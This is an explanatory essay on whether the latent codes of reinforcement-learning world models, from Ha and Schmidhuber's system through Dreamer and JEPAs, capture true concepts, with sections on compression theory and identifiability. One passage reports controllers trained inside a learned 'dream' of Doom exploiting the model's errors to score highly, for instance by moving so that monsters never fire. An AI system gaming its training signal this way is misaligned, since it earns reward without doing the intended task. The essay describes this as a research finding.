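# Compressed world models in reinforcement learning: do their latent representations hold useful concepts and truth?

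## How a world model compresses experience

A world model is a learned model that predicts what an environment will do next, usually given an agent's action. World models are used mainly in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Some agents learn only from what happens when they act, but in model-based reinforcement learning the agent also has a world model. It can use the model to plan, by comparing the predicted results of several action sequences before choosing one, or to practise, by learning from predicted experience instead of real experience. Such practice matters most where real experience is slow or expensive to gather, as with a robot that can break.

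In one driving game, seen from above, the computer draws a new track for each run. The agent steers, accelerates and brakes, and earns reward for covering as much of the track as it can in as little time as possible. It receives only a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels, which is 12,288 numbers at three colour values per pixel. Far fewer quantities determine the picture: the car's position, its direction and the bends in the road. These quantities and the car's speed are the world variables, the real quantities that produce the observations but that the agent never receives directly.

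The pictures compress well because so few quantities account for so many pixels. Many world models exploit this by turning each picture, or a history of pictures, into a short list of numbers called a latent code (also a latent representation or an embedding) and making their predictions in that code. They usually learn the code without labels, so no one specifies which number should stand for the steering angle. A code for one picture is not enough, since a still picture of a car does not show how fast it is going. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) therefore requires a latent state to do more than compress. The state has to summarise more of the world than the current observation shows, change over time in a way that constrains what comes next, and reflect the consequences of the agent's actions.

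### The 2018 system of Ha and Schmidhuber

The driving game is a real benchmark called CarRacing. Ha and Schmidhuber were the first to solve it, in *World Models* (2018), with the system that made the term "world model" popular. They revived an idea that Schmidhuber had first worked on in 1990 and built the system from three parts, which they trained one after another. They first recorded the pictures and actions from 10,000 runs in which an agent pressed the controls at random.

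The vision part is a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that train together. The encoder turns a picture into a latent code, and the decoder turns the code back into a picture. For each picture, the encoder outputs 32 averages and 32 spreads, which describe 32 bell curves, and the code is one random draw from each curve. Training reduces both the squared difference between the original picture and the rebuilt one and a penalty for codes whose bell curves stray from the standard one. The penalty limits how much information a code can carry. Training a code so that the observation can be rebuilt from it is called reconstruction. Here the encoder shrinks each picture from 12,288 numbers to 32, a ratio of 384 to one.

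The memory part is a recurrent neural network, which carries a hidden state of 256 numbers from one time step to the next. From the current code zₜ, the action aₜ and the hidden state hₜ, it predicts a probability distribution over the next code, P(zₜ₊₁ | aₜ, zₜ, hₜ). This distribution combines five bell curves, so it can represent several quite different possible futures.

The controller computes steering, acceleration and braking as weighted sums of the 32 numbers in the code and the 256 in the hidden state. It has only 867 parameters, compared with about 4.3 million in the autoencoder and 422,000 in the memory network. An evolutionary algorithm tuned the controller's parameters by testing 64 controllers at a time, running each through the game 16 times, and drawing the next batch from near the best scorers. Only the controller was trained using the reward, while the other two parts learned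 to compress and predict without any information about the game's goal.

The game counts as solved at an average score of 900 over 100 tracks. With the code alone, the controller averaged 632 (spread 251), and it wobbled and missed sharp corners. Adding a layer to the controller raised the average to 788. When Ha and Schmidhuber instead gave the simple controller both the code and the memory network's hidden state, it averaged 906 (spread 21). The best earlier entry on the public leaderboard scored 838.

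On this driving game, having a memory explains the gain at least as well as having learned something about driving through prediction. Tallec, Blier and Kalainathan (2018) rebuilt the system and described in a blog post what happened when they left the memory network untrained, with its initial random weights. The agent scored 870, against 860 for their version with a trained network, a difference far smaller than the spread of 120 in each result. Their explanation is that even a random recurrent network blends successive codes and so retains some trace of the car's velocity, which a single frame lacks.

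### Practising in a dream

Ha and Schmidhuber's second experiment relied much more on the model's predictions. In a scenario from the shooting game Doom, monsters across a room throw fireballs that the agent must dodge. The score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and a score of 750 counts as solving the task. Each code now had 64 numbers, and the memory network also predicted whether the agent was about to die. With that addition, the network could replace the game entirely. It produced a code, the controller chose an action, and the network produced the next code, without any pictures. Ha and Schmidhuber called this training inside a dream.

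At first the controllers cheated. Some found ways of moving for which the dream's monsters never fired at all, and others made fireballs vanish as they formed. The real game allows neither. The memory network only approximates the game, and the controller has access to its whole hidden state, so a search for high scores also turns up the places where the approximation fails. Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was a temperature setting, which controls how much randomness enters when the network draws the next code. They trained controllers at five temperatures and then tested each in the real game:

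| Temperature | Score in the dream | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the dream could not fire whatever the agent did, so the controller was nearly perfect there but slightly worse in the real game than an agent acting at random, which scores 210. Adding randomness made the model's errors less predictable and so harder to exploit, though it did not make the model more accurate. The best controller beat the real game by a wide margin although its dream did not keep a steady count of the monsters. A model can therefore be wrong about something as basic as the number of enemies and still be good for training.

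*World Models* also warns that an autoencoder trained on its own can encode irrelevant details and miss relevant ones. Its autoencoder reproduced the brick patterns on Doom's side walls in detail, although no decision depended on them. In the driving game, it failed to reproduce the road tiles that earn the agent reward. This would be expected from a squared error over pixels, which gives wall and road pixels equal weight. The paper notes that unsupervised learning "cannot, by definition, know what will be useful for the task at ..." It suggests training the autoencoder together with a network that predicts reward, but adds that the resulting code might not be reusable for a different task.

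### Dreamer and its loss

Danijar Hafner and collaborators followed that suggestion in Dreamer, a family of agents that train their encoder, decoder, memory and reward predictor together while they play. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third generation, which handled more than 150 tasks with one fixed configuration and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a hand-made curriculum.

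At each time step, a recurrent network updates its state hₜ from the previous state, code and action. The encoder then uses hₜ and the new image xₜ to produce a code zₜ, which in Dreamer is a set of discrete choices. A separate network, the dynamics predictor, predicts the code from hₜ alone. The encoder and the dynamics predictor therefore give two probability distributions over the same code, q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) and p(zₜ | hₜ).

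Training lowers a single number, the loss. Dreamer's loss adds up five terms at every time step. The first three each contain −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to what happened, so a higher probability means a lower loss.

- Reconstruction: −ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ). The decoder must rebuild the picture from the state and the code.
- Reward: −ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ). The model must predict the reward rₜ that came with this step.
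- Continuation: −ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ). The model must predict the flag cₜ, which is 1 while the game goes on and 0 when it ends.
- Dynamics: max(1, KL[sg(q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ)]). The blind forecast must move towards the encoder's code.
- Representation: 0.1 × max(1, KL[q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ sg(p(zₜ | hₜ))]). The encoder's code must move towards the blind forecast, which is to say that it must become easier to predict.

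KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they agree. Stop-gradient, written sg, holds whatever is inside it fixed, so the dynamics term changes only the forecast and the representation term changes only the code. The factor of 0.1 makes the representation term's effect much weaker. The floor of 1 switches both terms off once the forecast and code nearly agree. Hafner and his co-authors added the floor to prevent codes that are trivial to predict because they contain no information about the picture.

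Two further networks learn to behave. A critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given state and an actor chooses actions, and both learn from imagined sequences of codes, 16 steps long, without any pictures. They can make no use of anything the code leaves out. The reconstruction term is there, in Hafner and colleagues' words, "to ensure informative representations", and an earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), reported that Dreamer's performance rests predominantly on it. (The successor, Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap present in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, has a new objective and architecture.)

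None of the five terms includes speed, heading or the edge of the road. Dreamer's design doesn't include objects or laws of motion either. Researchers call such structure a prior, or inductive bias, when they impose it on a model before it sees data. If the code comes to represent any of these things, it does so because that lowers the loss.

### Predicting codes in place of pictures

*Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) repeats the common objection that reconstruction may bias codes towards pixel-level detail of little relevance to behaviour. One response is latent prediction, which trains the model to predict the latent code of a later or hidden observation rather than its pixels. The best-known models of this type are joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. A JEPA has an encoder and a predictor but no decoder.

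*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) uses about the simplest kind of world model. The encoder turns the current picture into a code, zₜ, and the next picture into zₜ₊₁. The predictor takes zₜ and the action and outputs a guess at the next code, ẑₜ₊₁. The prediction loss is the squared distance between the guess and the actual code, ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖². To act, the agent encodes a picture of the goal and searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted final code is close to the goal's code.

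On its own, this loss can be minimised by a code that contains no information about the road. If the encoder and predictor both output 32 zeros for every picture, every prediction is exactly right and the loss is zero. This failure, in which the encoder gives every input nearly the same code, is called collapse. Reconstruction prevents it because a decoder can't rebuild 12,288 varied numbers from a constant. Latent prediction needs another safeguard. Some designers freeze an encoder that has already learned from other images. Others compare the prediction with the output of a slowly updated copy of the encoder, or penalise codes that vary too little. Maes and colleagues project the codes onto 1,024 random directions and penalise projections that don't look like a bell curve, which rules out a constant code.

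These guards keep the codes spread out, but that doesn't ensure the codes hold useful information. Hu (2026), in *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, trained encoders with three of the standard guards on pictures of a cup that a push can either slide or tip over. None of the encoders collapsed, but all three mixed the codes of tipped cups with those of upright ones, even though a slide can be undone and a tip cannot. Hu was proposing a rival method, but the distinction between spread-out codes and useful ones holds regardless. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) argues more generally that most remedies act on overall statistics such as variance, and that a code can satisfy all of these while losing the information that governs how things move.

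### Predicting only what matters for reward

The other way to drop the pictures is more radical. Under value equivalence, a model has to be right about reward, value and good actions, and may be wrong about anything else. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the idea its formal definition. It starts from a one-step look-ahead, the Bellman operator, which scores a state s as the reward expected now plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands next:

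Tπv(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

Here π is the policy (the agent's rule for choosing the action A), S′ is the next state, v is a value function, which assigns a value to each state, and γ is a discount slightly below one. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies and a set of value functions if this calculation gives the same answer in both models for every policy and function in those sets.

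Suppose the road splits around an island, the car goes left or right with equal chance, and both branches are worth 10 points. A model that always predicts "left" is wrong about the road, but its look-ahead correctly gives 10. If we then add a second value function, for a task in which the left branch is worth 10 and the right branch nothing, the true look-ahead for that task is 5. The model's is still 10, so the model is no longer value-equivalent. Grimm and colleagues proved that as the sets of policies and functions grow, the class of value-equivalent models shrinks until only the perfect model of the environment remains, if the models under consideration include it. With a single task, many false models may work equally well. Grimm and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a simpler model saves memory and computation without hurting performance. They count MuZero, DeepMind's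 agent for board games and Atari, among the successes that value equivalence explains.

### The assumption

Designers in the first two traditions tend to hope for more than a high score. Ha and Schmidhuber wrote that their 32 numbers capture "the essence of each image frame". *Equilibrium World Models* (2026) makes a stronger claim about its JEPA, that an encoder trained by predicting codes must keep exactly what a one-step forecast requires and discards everything else. Such remarks rest on the testable assumption that a latent code good enough to rebuild or predict an agent's observations must contain useful concepts and be true of the world.

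Here, a concept is a distinction that recurs across many situations and that the rest of the agent can act on, such as whether the car is skidding. Truth is harder to define, because a list of 32 numbers is not a statement. Researchers mean at least four different things when they say that a code represents the world correctly, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

### Four senses in which a code can be true

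The most demanding sense is that the code matches the world variables. Suppose that world variables s produce observations x through some reversible process. The blog post *What is the "Correct" Definition of World Modeling?* defines an encoder as having learned a world model "up to T" if its output for x always equals T(s), where T is a simple transformation such as reordering the variables or flipping their signs. For the driving game, the code would consist of position, heading, speed and so on, perhaps in a different order. (The input would have to be several frames, since one frame does not determine speed.) T must be simple because almost any code that loses no information would meet the definition if T could be arbitrary. An identifiability result is a proof that every optimal solution recovers the world variables up to a stated ambiguity of this kind. Such proofs need extra assumptions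 about the world, the tasks or the learner.

A second sense requires only that one can read the world variables from the code. To test this, researchers usually freeze the encoder and fit a linear probe, a weighted sum of the code's numbers that predicts, say, the car's speed, then check it on new pictures. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), Li, Viégas and Wattenberg build their definition on this practice. They say a network contains a world model if some simple function maps its internal state to a simplified description of the world, even if the rest of the code holds irrelevant detail such as brick patterns. An equally simple function must not be able to read the same description from the raw input, since otherwise the network has learned nothing. Accurate prediction is not enough, because a lookup table can predict every next board in noughts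 and crosses, and they see no use in calling that a model of the game. They point out that a system of the Ha and Schmidhuber type does not necessarily contain a world model by this definition. A successful probe also does not show whether the controller uses what the probe found.

A world model also has to predict what happens next, particularly under actions the agent has never tried. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call a model faithful if it meets two conditions. First, encoding the state that the real world reaches after an action must give the same code as encoding the starting state and letting the model apply that action. Second, two different states of the world must never share a code. The conditions cover every sequence of actions, including those missing from the training data. The Doom dream failed because the controllers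 moved in ways that the random recordings had not covered, and the model's forecasts there were wrong. Situations like these, which differ in kind from the training data, are called out of distribution.

A world model can predict badly even when its code is perfectly readable, as Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed with a simulated pole balanced on a cart. They used the system's true state as the model's code and added noise only to the prediction step. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, but the agent's reward fell as the noise grew.

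The last sense concerns whether a code marks statements as true or false. There is evidence that large language models do something like this. Probing studies have found directions in their internal states that separate true statements from false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect in a one-layer network and traced one way it can arise. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements in the training text, and false ones near false ones, a model can learn to tell them apart because doing so helps it predict the next words. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that these directions were reliable mainly for recalled facts, and that they failed when judging a statement required the model to compute and store intermediate results. An ordinary driving model has no statements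 to mark. Its code could contain the car's exact speed and still have nothing that corresponds to the sentence "the car is going too fast" being true.

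## Why compression is expected to find the truth, and where the argument breaks

The assumption that a good code must be true owes much to a theory that Ray Solomonoff began in the 1960s, in which the shortest description of past observations is also the best guide to future ones. The theory holds up well under its own assumptions, but it describes a compressor that loses no information and can search every possible program. A trained encoder loses some information and can search only a limited set of programs.

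### Choosing the shortest description

An efficient code gives short codewords to common events and long ones to rare events. *The Minimum Description Length Principle* (2016) gives the example of Samuel Morse, who assigned a single dot to "e", the most frequent letter in English. In an ideal code, an event with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so an event with a probability of one half takes one bit and one with a probability of one eighth takes three. Anyone who predicts data better can therefore write it in fewer bits.

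The minimum description length principle uses this fact to choose between hypotheses. Suppose a sender wants to pass some data E to a receiver. The sender can first state a hypothesis h, and then send the data in a code based on h. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025), which applies a close relative of the principle, gives the total length as

C(h, E) = C(h) + C(E | h) = −log₂ P(h) − log₂ P(E | h)

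The best hypothesis is the one with the smallest total. Imagine that a track in the driving game has 1,000 bends, of which 900 turn left, and that the sender has to list them in order:

| Hypothesis | Bits to state it | Bits for the bends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right are equally likely | about 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% of bends turn left | 7 | 469 | 476 |
| The bends are exactly this list | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

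Seven bits can name any whole percentage, since they distinguish 128 values. Under the second hypothesis, a left bend takes 0.15 bits and a right bend 3.32, so the whole list takes 469 bits. The third hypothesis fits perfectly but saves nothing, because it is a copy of the data. The essay *Occam's Razor* makes the same point with a coin. The claim that someone fixed a coin to show HTTHHT makes those six flips 64 times as likely as the claim that the coin is fair. That saves six bits in describing the flips, but spelling out the sequence in the claim takes six bits.

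The answer also depends on the amount of data. After only six bends, five of them to the left, even a well-chosen percentage needs 10.9 bits (7 to state the percentage and 3.9 to encode the bends), against 6 for equal odds. Under this principle, we therefore keep the simpler hypothesis until there is enough data for a more complex one to reduce the total number of bits.

### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

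Solomonoff induction extends this reasoning to every hypothesis a computer could run. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain it using Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on some fixed general-purpose computer. A program that outputs a thousand 9s can be short, but one that outputs a thousand random digits can't be much shorter than the digits themselves.

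Solomonoff's predictor, M, takes a weighted average of the predictions of all computable environments, where an environment is a rule that assigns probabilities to observations. Each environment ν starts with a weight of 2^−K(ν), where K(ν) is the length in bits of its shortest program, so each extra bit halves the weight. The weights then shift towards the environments that predicted well. Another way to get nearly the same predictor is to feed a computer random coin flips as its program and measure how often the output begins with what the agent has seen. Short programs contribute most because coin flips are much more likely to produce them.

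If μ is the true environment, the predictor's total expected squared error over an endless sequence is limited:

Σₜ E[(M(xₜ | x₍<t₎) − μ(xₜ | x₍<t₎))²] < K(μ) ln 2 + a constant

If a program of 1,000 bits could generate the observations, the total error would stay below about 693 plus the constant, however long the sequence. The errors must therefore shrink towards zero. The theorem assumes only that the environment is computable. The future need not resemble the past, since a world that changes its rules halfway just has a longer program. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* notes that the guarantee is most useful for long sequences of low complexity.

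Past experience also makes later prediction easier. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a complex picture, about a million bits long, that repeats forever. Before the first copy arrives, the bound allows for roughly a million errors. After one copy, the short program "repeat that" is enough to predict the rest, so few errors remain.

This strongly supports one of the four senses of truth, correct prediction, at least for an observer that doesn't act. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any part of the predictor will match the car's position, or that a simple probe could read the position from the predictor.

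### Curiosity as progress in compression

Jürgen Schmidhuber connected this theory to agents that explore. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2007) used "world model" as another name for a short program that compresses what an agent has observed. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) described the full method. The agent stores everything it observes and uses some of its computing time to look for better ways to compress the record. It receives a reward proportional to the number of bits each improvement saves, and it learns to choose actions that lead to more such rewards.

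In the example of the bends, an agent that moves from equal odds to the 90% rule saves 524 bits. It earns that reward once, and then the bends become boring. A dark room soon becomes boring too, because the agent can compress it almost completely. A screen of random static is boring because learning cannot compress it. Only data with regularities that the agent has yet to learn stays interesting.

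Schmidhuber also claimed that a predictive network, to compress a long history, will form reusable internal symbols for whatever keeps recurring. Later designers rely on this claim about concepts. The network might form a symbol for daylight, because the sun rises every day, or one for a typical face, so that it can store each new face as differences from the typical one. Schmidhuber's main example is Newton's law of gravity, a short piece of code that compresses many observations of falling objects.

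The paper's only support for the claim about symbols is its remark that researchers often see such codes in predictive networks. It also explicitly assumes that, in realistic worlds, a better explanation of the past helps to predict the future. Newton's law is a favourable case because physicists can separately measure the quantities in the short program. Other short programs may not contain such quantities.

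### When the search is only approximate

No general method can find the shortest program for arbitrary data, so nobody can run Solomonoff induction exactly. Rathmanner and Hutter defend it as a standard for judging practical methods, much as perfect play is a standard for chess programs. A network trained on sequences from many environments can approximate Solomonoff induction.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out how much of the guarantee survives. Suppose a network's average loss is within η bits of the ideal predictor's, and a particular environment has weight w in the training mix. The network's total squared error in that environment is then at most about

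1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

For an environment with a weight of one in a million and a gap of a hundredth of a bit, the first term is about 20 and the second is 10,000, so almost all of the possible error comes from the approximation.

Li and Teng proved that this bound cannot be improved in general by more than a constant factor. They changed the ideal predictor so that, after one very unusual opening, it guesses at random for a long stretch. This hardly affects its average loss, because the opening almost never occurs. But in an environment that always starts with that opening, the predictor errs repeatedly. Solomonoff's weights make complex environments the unusual ones, so the extra error can grow as η × 2^K(μ).

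The extra error is much smaller, only of order η, when averaged over environments by their training weights. Li and Teng built their bad predictor by hand and did not show that ordinary training produces one, but their result means that a low average loss doesn't rule out serious errors in a rare situation, even for a model that compresses losslessly. They see this as a reason to add important but uncommon cases to the training data.

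### The choice of description language

The shortest description also depends on the language. For any string, however complicated, someone could build a computer on which a one-bit program prints it. Rathmanner and Hutter regard this as a nuisance that arises only with contrived machines. They argue that a short program can translate between any two natural computers, so complexities measured on the two differ by at most the length of that program. They admit that this requires first agreeing which machines count as natural, and that picking the most natural one is circular.

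A fixed difference matters a great deal for a small data set, though hardly at all over an endless sequence. A translator of a few thousand bits would outweigh the 524 bits that separated the hypotheses about the bends. The problem is worse for an agent that acts. Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, cites a result by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter about AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff induction to choose its actions. They showed that AIXI is optimal only if its performance is measured with the same reference machine it uses.

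Bennett (2023) argues in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* that we should choose the hypothesis that rules out the least while still fitting the examples, even if it isn't the shortest. A hypothesis's weakness is the number of statements in the language that contain everything it asserts. For example, "all things are blue crabs" is short but not weak, because it rules out so much.

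In one of Bennett's examples, a language has six permitted statements, each a set of symbols. The hypothesis {z} is part of two of them and {j, k} is part of four. Both give the right answers on the known examples. Choosing by description length gives {z}, which has one symbol, while choosing the weakest hypothesis, meaning the one that allows the most statements, gives {j, k}. Bennett proved that if all tasks the language can express are equally likely, the weakest hypothesis has the best chance of working on a larger task. This is because each extra statement a hypothesis allows doubles the number of tasks it can serve.

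Bennett also tested the idea on binary arithmetic with four bits of input, which gives 16 possible examples. A program was given some of them and had to recover the whole rule. After 14 examples of addition, the weakest hypothesis succeeded in 68% of trials and the shortest in 24%. For multiplication, the figures were 46% and 21%. After six examples of addition, the rates were nearly equal, at 11% and 10%.

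The proof is open to challenge because it assumes that all tasks are equally likely. Solomonoff's weights are based on the opposite assumption, that simple regularities are more common than complicated ones, and if that is right, the proof no longer applies. Bennett accepts that another measure could do better on a suitable selection of tasks. The arithmetic tests are also very small, and they compare only the lengths of hypotheses that already fit perfectly, so they don't test the trade-off between length and fit.

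Bennett's 2024 paper proposes an explanation for why short hypotheses often generalise. With an unlimited vocabulary, any idea could have a one-symbol name, so a hypothesis's length would be unrelated to how well it generalises. Real vocabularies are finite, and engineers or natural selection have shaped them to be versatile, so broadly useful ideas tend to get short names. If this is right, compression works because the vocabulary was already well chosen. Bennett notes that a neural network's architecture sets its vocabulary. The usefulness of a latent code would then come partly from the designer's prior.

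### What a lossy code leaves out

The argument so far has assumed that the compressor must reproduce its data exactly, but an autoencoder with a 32-number code can discard information. Its error measure determines what it discards.

For a quantity that varies along a bell curve, information theory gives the number of bits in the best possible code:

R = max(0, ½ log₂(variance / D))

Here D is the squared error that the code allows in each quantity. Suppose that in a shooting game the background has a variance of 100 and a bullet has a variance of 1, because the bullet is small and changes few pixels. With D = 2, the background gets ½ log₂ 50, or about 2.8 bits. The bullet gets no bits, even though the player's survival depends on it, because leaving it out produces an error of only 1, which is below the limit.

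Leaving out the bullet is the correct solution to the problem the designer set. Each extra bit spent on a quantity cuts its squared error to a quarter. Another bit for the background would reduce its error by 1.5, from 2 to 0.5, while a first bit for the bullet would reduce its error by only 0.75. A better encoder or a longer search would lead to the same result. A lossless code would have to keep the bullet, because the exact picture can't be rebuilt without it.

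Two simple remedies are to use a larger code or to change the error measure. A larger code lowers the allowed error, D. The bullet starts to receive bits once D falls below 1, and it gets half a bit at D = 0.5. Changing the measure so that errors in the bullet count a hundred times as much gives the bullet the same 2.8 bits as the background. This second remedy works only if someone knows that bullets matter, which is the difficulty Ha and Schmidhuber met with their brick walls and missing road tiles.

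### Reconstruction and recognition

Photographs show the same effect. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, sorted the directions in which images vary by how much pixel variance each explains. They then removed some of the directions from every image in TinyImageNet, a collection of small labelled photographs, and trained a standard image classifier on what was left. With the top directions, which held 90% of the pixel variance, the classifier reached 45% accuracy. With a set of bottom directions holding only 20% of the variance, it reached 55%. (The sets overlap, which is why the shares add up to more than 100%.)

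An autoencoder that minimises squared error first learns the directions in which its training data vary most. Balestriero and LeCun proved this for a simplified linear case and observed it in deeper networks, which learned the directions of least variation exponentially more slowly. The reconstructed images can therefore look good long before the latent code is much use for telling objects apart.

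How much this matters depends on the images. For images without a background, the two goals agreed well even when the code had only a fifth as many dimensions as the input. Detailed backgrounds, finer categories and higher resolution all reduced the agreement. A large enough autoencoder trained for long enough will also learn the useful features, so the criticism applies mainly to small codes and short training. It also concerns object recognition, whereas a driving agent needs to know where the road is, and a wide road may well be among the top directions.

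Changing the training task can align reconstruction more closely with recognition, without any labels. In a denoising autoencoder, the encoder receives a damaged image and the decoder must produce the original. Balestriero and LeCun showed that masking, which hides patches of the image, can improve the alignment. The best patch size depended on the data, and for a set of handwritten Arabic digits, masks larger than a single pixel made the alignment worse. In their linear analysis, adding Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount drawn from a bell curve, cannot improve the alignment for any recognition task.

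Reconstruction error also doesn't show which code is more useful. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on photographs from ten categories and gave one of each pair an additional classification loss. At the same reconstruction error, classification accuracy could range from 50% to almost 90%.

Akshay Ghandikota studied this gap in *The 'Ill-Posed' Reconstruction Gap of Masked Autoencoders*, a senior thesis advised by Balestriero at Brown University. The thesis compared 586 models spanning two encoder sizes, five decoders and three learning rates. Each model reconstructed images from inputs missing three quarters of their patches, and a linear probe then classified the images into ten categories using the model's code. Among models with nearly equal reconstruction error, probe accuracy varied by 55 to 65 percentage points. Within each combination of encoder and decoder, the correlation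 between error and accuracy was weak.

These figures overstate how much ordinary training varies. Ghandikota added a classification loss to most of the models and in many of them gave it a negative weight, which rewards the encoder for making the categories harder to read. Accuracy was about 73 to 75% with a strong positive weight and about 10%, the level of chance, with a strong negative one. Models without this loss were near chance according to the thesis's text, but between the two groups according to a caption. The experiment still shows that a decoder can rebuild images about equally well from codes that differ greatly in what a linear probe can read.

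### Why predicting codes can need less data

*Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect more from latent prediction. It uses an artificial language with a known hidden structure. Each sentence starts as one hidden symbol. A rule chosen at random from m possible rules replaces that symbol with a short group of symbols, and each of those is replaced in the same way, for L rounds in total. The learner sees only the final symbols, the tokens, and has to work out the hidden symbols that produced them.

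The learner can do this by finding synonyms. If a hidden symbol a can turn into either 000 or 101, both groups will appear in the same surroundings equally often, and a learner that notices this can treat them as one thing. The evidence gets weaker with each unresolved rule between a group and what the learner is predicting, and each such rule multiplies the required number of examples by m.

A learner that always predicts tokens must work through more rules to reach each higher level. It needs about v × m^(L+1) sentences, where v is the number of symbols per level, m is the number of rules per symbol and L is the number of levels. A learner that predicts its own codes can use the symbols it has already found as both clues and targets. The distance therefore stays at three rules on every level, and it needs only about v × m³ sentences. With ten rules per symbol and five levels, the token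 learner needs about a thousand times as many sentences.

Korchinski and colleagues proved the lower figure for a clustering algorithm, under some conditions on the grammar. They then trained data2vec, an existing method in which a network sees part of an input and predicts the internal activity of a slowly updated copy of itself that sees the whole input. With four levels, the amount of data it needed grew roughly as m^2.8, close to the predicted m^3. Networks of the same size that predicted missing tokens followed the steeper law.

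This is the clearest case here of compression finding real concepts, because the hidden symbols exist and the learner recovers them. But the language is much simpler than a video game. Its hierarchy has a fixed shape, every group of symbols has only one possible parent, and there is no distracting background. Korchinski and colleagues also expect both kinds of learner to reach the same representation with enough data, so the advantage is efficiency.

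Neither learner can recover the top symbol without labels. That symbol is equally likely to be any of the v possibilities and leaves no other trace in the sentence, so nothing in the data shows which of the groups below it belong together. A few labelled examples solve the problem. An agent may face a similar problem if two situations look alike and develop alike, but only one brings a reward.

### A world too big to compress

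Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton question whether an agent could ever hold a complete model, whatever its training objective. Their big world hypothesis, from 2024, is that in many problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. It can't perceive the full state of the world or store the right value or action for every state, so it has to approximate. It may do better to keep adjusting to its current surroundings than to look for one final model.

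Solomonoff's theorem assumes a predictor that considers every computable world and can run a program for each. A real agent doesn't fit this assumption because it is one small part of its world, which may also contain other agents as complicated as itself.

Even if an agent needs to compress only its own experience, storing that experience is easier than finding the regularities in it, and a complete record of one life still leaves out most of the world. Schmidhuber estimated in 2008 that half of the brain's storage capacity could hold a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits per second, a rate comparable to that of a film of reasonable quality, or to about one uncompressed picture per second from the driving game.

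Another reply is that a small agent can still act well in a big world if it models only what affects its reward, as value equivalence allows. But such a model will not be true of the whole world.

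## When a learned code provably matches the hidden variables of the world

A code can match the world's hidden variables only if the observations determine those variables, and in general they don't. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that if independent variables produce the observations through an unrestricted process, infinitely many other sets of independent variables explain the same observations equally well. An encoder that loses no information could learn any of these sets. Identifiability proofs therefore need extra assumptions, and their value depends on whether real agents meet them.

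### Why observations alone are not enough

The mathematician Darmois published the construction behind this result in 1952. Suppose a learner observes two numbers in the driving game, the sharpness of the bend and the car's speed, and drivers slow down for sharp bends. We can replace each speed with its rank among all the speeds recorded at equally sharp bends, from 0 for the slowest to 1 for the fastest. The rank of speed v at a bend of sharpness b is P(speed < v | bend = b). Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at every sharpness, so rank is independent of sharpness, and we can work out the speed from the sharpness and rank together.

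We can't conclude that the hidden variables are the bends and this rank, which we might call the driver's boldness, because we could also keep the speed and rank the bends among those taken at the same speed. That pair is just as independent and keeps just as much information, and the same is true of a pair that starts from almost any mixture of speed and sharpness. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that no assumption about how the individual variables are distributed solves this problem. The linear case, in which each observation is a weighted sum of the variables, is much easier because the only obstacle is variables that follow bell curves.

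Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, gave a version in which every false variable mixes all the true ones. Their recipe has four steps:

1. Replace each variable with its rank, which spreads it evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each rank to the matching value on a standard bell curve.
3. Rotate the resulting cloud of points so that every new coordinate depends on every old one.
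4. Undo the second step and then the first.

When variables are independent and each follows a standard bell curve, their joint distribution is symmetric in every direction, so rotating it leaves it unchanged. The new variables are therefore also independent, and each still follows a standard bell curve. A decoder that reverses the rotation and then draws the picture as before will produce the same pictures, so a learner that sees only the pictures can't tell which set of variables is real.

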